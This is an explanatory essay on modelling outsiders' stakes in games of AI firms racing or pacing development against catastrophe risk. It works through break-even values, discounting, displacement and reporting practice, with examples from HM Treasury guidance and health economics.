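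Anyone who wants to influence the regulator will also want to influence the proxy. If the proxy is a single commissioner who can block a release worth 10 to a developer, the developer would pay up to 10 to change the commissioner's mind, perhaps by promising a job. Giving the proxy more power makes it a more valuable target. A randomly chosen panel is harder to influence. The developer would have to persuade 31 of 60 members to win a majority, and those members have no campaigns to fund and no role after the panel ends.

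However, random selection doesn't protect a panel from bad information. If the 60 members hear only the developer's estimate of the hospital's loss, which is 1, they will approve the hasty release, as the misinformed regulator did. An organiser can reduce this risk by inviting the hospital to give its own figure and by letting the panel choose some of the witnesses. If a company runs the panel, it decides whether to take these steps.

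## Testing whether the conclusion survives

Once someone has supplied a figure for the outsiders' loss, the modeller has to check whether it changes the advice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which Fudenberg and Koh ask when competing AI firms will slow down without government intervention, is a good model to check in full because it has few quantities. Adding outsiders reverses its conclusion under one assumption about their stake but not under another.

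### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the model, two firms develop AI, and each can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's.

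Firms that race develop at full speed whatever happens, while firms that pace stay level with the threshold and may wait for a rival if they get ahead.

Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 6% and lowers its rival's by 2%, so profits grow by 4% a year when both race. If the threshold advances at half speed, profits grow by 2% a year when both pace. With these numbers, the three regions that Fudenberg and Koh find are as follows.

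| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Both firms race |
| From 2% to 3% | Both race or both pace |
| Above 3% | Both pace |

If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each loses 3 points of growth from its own slowdown and gains 1 point from its rival's, a net loss of 2 points. Slowing together is therefore worthwhile if it avoids a risk above 2%. A leading firm that slows alone loses the full 3 points, so when the risk is between 2% and 3%, slowing is worthwhile only if the rival slows as well.

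These cutoffs assume that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the risk rises with distance, the regions depend on the constant risk that would give racing the same value as the rising risk does.

### What racing is worth to the firms

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They discount future profits at 6% a year, and racing carries a constant 1% yearly risk of disaster. The risk works like an addition to the discount rate. In units of today's yearly profit, the two courses are worth

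racing = 1 ÷ (0.06 − 0.04 + 0.01) = 33.3

pacing = 1 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02) = 25

The risk is below 2%, so the firms race, and both do better by racing. Threats to race would not change this, because Fudenberg and Koh show that such threats can sustain permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much to the firms as racing.

They do not claim that racing is good for anyone else. But a reader who judged the result by the firms' payoffs would conclude that nobody should slow the firms down.

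### Adding the outsiders

Suppose outsiders have a stake worth w a year, measured in units of the two firms' combined yearly profit today, and a disaster would destroy this stake too. If w stays constant, the stake's total value is w ÷ 0.06 when the firms pace and w ÷ 0.07 when they race.

| | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| The two firms | 33.3 | 25 |
| Outsiders whose stake stays constant | 14.3w | 16.7w |
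| Outsiders whose stake grows as fast as profits | 33.3w | 25w |

With a constant stake, pacing lowers the firms' payoff by 8.3 and reduces the outsiders' losses by 2.4w, so pacing gives the higher total once w exceeds 3.5. If the firms together earn $100 billion a year, that threshold is $350 billion a year, or about $43 for each person alive.

If the outsiders' stake grows as fast as profits, racing is the better choice however large w is. The outsiders then face the same choice as the firms, 2 points of extra growth for a 1% risk, and they gain from it. A larger w multiplies their gains and losses equally, so it cancels out, as the number of people did in Jones's calculation of growth and risk. Outsiders with a constant stake bear the risk but get no extra growth, so racing only harms them.

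Most people probably have both kinds of stake. If the constant part is u and the growing part is v, pacing wins when

u > 3.5 × (1 + v)

If outsiders gain as much from AI as the firms earn from it, v is 1 and the constant part has to exceed 7.

The size of each part depends on what counts as a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in the companion model of *Racing to Ruin*, mainly interpret the collapse as the end of the industry, but mention human extinction as the starkest case. Either event ends the firms' profits, so the distinction doesn't affect their payoffs, but it matters a great deal to outsiders. If only the industry collapses, outsiders lose the services AI provided, which become more valuable as the technology improves. If everyone dies, they also lose the rest of their lives, and much of what they value in life does not depend on how fast AI improves.

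The break-even value also depends on the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | w above which pacing wins |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 |
| Disaster risk of 0.5% a year | 11.7 |
| Disaster risk of 1.5% a year | 1.1 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 5.0 |
| Discount rate of 8% | 2.4 |
| Outsiders' losses discounted at 1.5%, firms' profits still at 6% | 0.3 |
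| Only the first ten years count | 1.2 |
| Outsiders' stake grows by 1% a year under racing and 0.5% under pacing | 5.5 |
| Outsiders' stake grows by 2% a year under racing and 1% under pacing | None |

A higher discount rate makes pacing look better here, because most of the firms' gain from racing comes from growth that compounds over decades. The 1.5% rate comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's guide to judging public spending. *The Green Book* discounts most effects at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, but it discounts effects on life and health at 1.5%, which leaves out the part of the rate that reflects rising incomes. A modeller who applies a company's discount rate to other people's lives can raise the break-even value more than tenfold.

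None of this changes what the firms do unless they count some of the outsiders' loss as their own. Fudenberg and Koh remark that firms would then pace more readily. In the example with w constant at 10, each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing only if it counts at least 17.5% of that loss as its own. Even then, both firms might race. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so if one firm slows down while an equally advanced rival keeps going, no one is safer.

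### When outsiders change the advice

Four features of the pacing example determine whether counting outsiders matters, and a modeller can look for them in any game.

**Does a player share the outsiders' loss?** A player who bears part of a loss has some reason to avoid it, and the players' combined payoff may then already favour caution. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the savings, but the workers it lays off spend less, and most of that lost demand falls on its rivals. If each layoff saves a firm 4 and costs each of ten equal firms, including itself, 0.6 in lost profit, the firm gains 3.4 and goes ahead, while its nine rivals lose 5.4 between them.

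The firms together lose 2, so a planner who counts only them already wants fewer layoffs. Adding the workers' lost wages strengthens the case for fewer layoffs and raises the tax needed, since a tax of 5.4 per layoff would cover only the rivals' loss.

However, sharing the loss from a disaster does not guarantee that firms gain by slowing down. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a race in which a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it, and all of them can gain from a slower race. In the pacing example, a disaster also ends both firms' profits, but the extra growth outweighs the danger. Since the firms' own total favours speed in that example, counting outsiders, who only lose, can reverse the verdict.

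**Do the outsiders share the gains?** In the pacing example, the answer determined whether any stake could be large enough. It can also matter more than the size of the danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares two ways for a lab to find computing power for extra safety research. The lab can take it from customers, who lose services now, or from the research that improves its models, which delays better services for customers.

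The paper finds that if finishing development would raise customers' services by more than a threshold amount, the lab should take resources for safety research from current customers. Below the threshold, it should also take them from its other research. Changing the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25% did not move the threshold. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore still agree on this advice, but a modeller who left out customers' later gains could not give it.

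*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes a state risk, which continues during a pause until safety research catches up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume a transition risk, which ends as soon as development stops. If both firms pause for the five years that safety research needs to catch up, and the risk is 1% a year, outsiders face a 4.9% chance of disaster during the pause under the first assumption and none under the second. A modeller who adds outsiders to either game has to decide which assumption fits the harm they would suffer.

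The danger in both games does not depend on how many people use the systems. If harm grows with use, the modeller has to consider what happens when every firm expands at once. In Pinter's model, such an expansion changes wages as well as the shared risk that investors ignore.

Development costs nothing in the pacing model, so the firms always make a profit and never leave. Suppose that starting a firm costs 28 in the same units. Firms that expect to race would start, since racing is worth 33.3, but firms that must pace would not, since pacing is worth only 25. A rule that requires pacing would prevent the product from existing. If outsiders gain nothing from the product, the rule is worthwhile once w exceeds 2.2, because the firms lose only the 5.3 they would have made after paying to start. If the firms have already spent the money, they cannot recover it by leaving, and the break-even value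 of w is 3.5 again.

Replacement can undo the benefit entirely. Suppose a third firm abroad is level with the other two and keeps racing when they slow down. The most advanced system is then as dangerous as before, so the outsiders gain nothing while the two firms lose profits. In that case, no value of w justifies a rule that binds only those two. HM Treasury asks officials to check for this kind of problem, which it calls displacement. For example, a subsidy in one area may draw businesses away from another.

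### The case for small models

Someone who only wants to know whether the firms will slow down can ignore the outsiders, because w does not enter either firm's payoff. Small models are good at such predictions. For example, Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond. With the numbers above and a risk of 2.1%, the threat of a race can sustain pacing only if progress becomes visible within about 2.6 years. At a risk of 2.5%, the limit rises to about 16 years.

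A stronger reason for keeping models small is that each added term gives the modeller another number to choose. If the outsiders' stake is set at 5, pacing wins when the stake is constant, but racing wins when it grows by 1% a year under racing and half as fast under pacing. Nobody can measure that growth rate precisely, so a modeller who wants a particular conclusion can find a plausible rate that produces it. A model that includes only two firms' profits has fewer numbers to adjust in this way.

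Leaving outsiders out of the model counts the effects on them as zero. Reporting the break-even value, meaning the size of those effects at which the conclusion would change, avoids having to choose a number. The two-firm model can still be used unchanged to predict behaviour, and a few lines of arithmetic can be added to judge the result. But if outsiders can respond, for instance by voting for a ban, the game has to change.

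Health economists often evaluate a treatment twice, once counting only the health payer's costs and once also counting wider costs such as lost work, so their studies show how often a wider count changes the result. *How relevant are social costs in economic evaluations?* reviewed 55 evaluations of treatments for Alzheimer's disease. Counting the wider costs reversed the result in 12 of them, with ten going from adding costs to saving money and two going the other way.

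Including wider costs mattered less for depression. *Considering the societal perspective in economic evaluations* found 19 estimates in which treatment saved money once these costs were included, but the decision changed in only two. The difference from Alzheimer's may arise because relatives provide much of the care for people with that disease. These studies cover medical treatments, so they can't show how often the conclusions of AI governance models would change. They do suggest that modellers should expect some conclusions to survive and should publish those results too.

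### Common errors

Double counting is a common error, and it can enter the pacing example through tax. Suppose the firms pay a fifth of their profits in tax, and a modeller adds the tax revenue to the outsiders' gains without subtracting it from profits. The firms' gain from racing then appears a fifth larger than it is, and the break-even value of w rises from 3.5 to 4.2.

For transfers of money such as taxes, HM Treasury lets officials include both sides or neither. Including both can change the ratio of benefits to costs. A project with benefits of 150 and costs of 100 has a ratio of 1.5. Adding a transfer of 100 to both reduces the ratio to 1.25, although the net gain is still 50.

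Another error is to claim a result for "society" without saying who belongs to it. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* found that health researchers often misstated or failed to make clear whose costs they had counted. Those who claimed to count society's costs usually added only a few items, such as lost work or travel.

HM Treasury defines society more exactly, as everyone resident in the United Kingdom. It leaves out visitors and potential residents, and makes exceptions such as foreign aid, where officials also count the recipient country. The definition can determine the conclusion. If the world's stake in the pacing example is 50 and one country holds 4% of it, an analysis for that country alone uses a stake of 2 and favours racing, while an analysis for the world favours pacing.

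The same stake of 2 shows why a modeller should fix welfare weights before seeing the result. Any weight above 1.75 makes pacing win, so someone who has already seen the unweighted answer can choose the weight that gives the answer they want. HM Treasury sets its weights by formula:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

If the outsiders earn half the national median, their weight is 2.46 and their weighted stake is 4.9, so pacing comes out ahead. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate from a review of international evidence, so HM Treasury requires officials to show the unweighted result beside the weighted one.

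### What to report

A reader who disagrees with a modeller about who should count, or how much, should be able to redo the calculation. That requires a few things beyond the usual description of the game:

- a list of the groups the modeller considered, which of them the welfare function includes, and why it leaves out the others;
- the result for each group before any weighting or adding up;
- separate statements of what the players will do and which outcome is best;
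- the break-even value of each important missing or uncertain stake, in units a reader can judge, and whether the real value is likely to be above it;
- the source of each number, and whether the modeller chose it before solving the model;
- the assumptions that reverse the advice, and those that the modeller changed without reversing it.

HM Treasury's guide already requires part of this. Officials must at least test how sensitive their preferred option is to its assumptions and calculate its break-even values ("switching values" in the guide).

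The result of a sensitivity test depends on which assumptions the analyst tests. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with a net benefit of about £580,000. If equipment costs are 40% higher than forecast, the project is still worth £432,000. But the net benefit disappears if the initial investment rises by 29%, from £2 million to about £2.58 million, or if the project's benefits fall by only 16%. Testing equipment costs alone would therefore make the project look safer than it is.

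Gan reports this kind of sensitivity for a race between three AI labs. The labs move faster than a common rule would allow because each lab wants to win the commercial prize and ignores the danger it creates for the others. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If Gan removes it second, only 39% of the gap disappears. The paper gives both figures and their average, 65%.

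It also repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, and the average falls to 44%. If the lower risk is more realistic, the labs' neglect of the danger they pose to one another explains more of the gap than the prize does.
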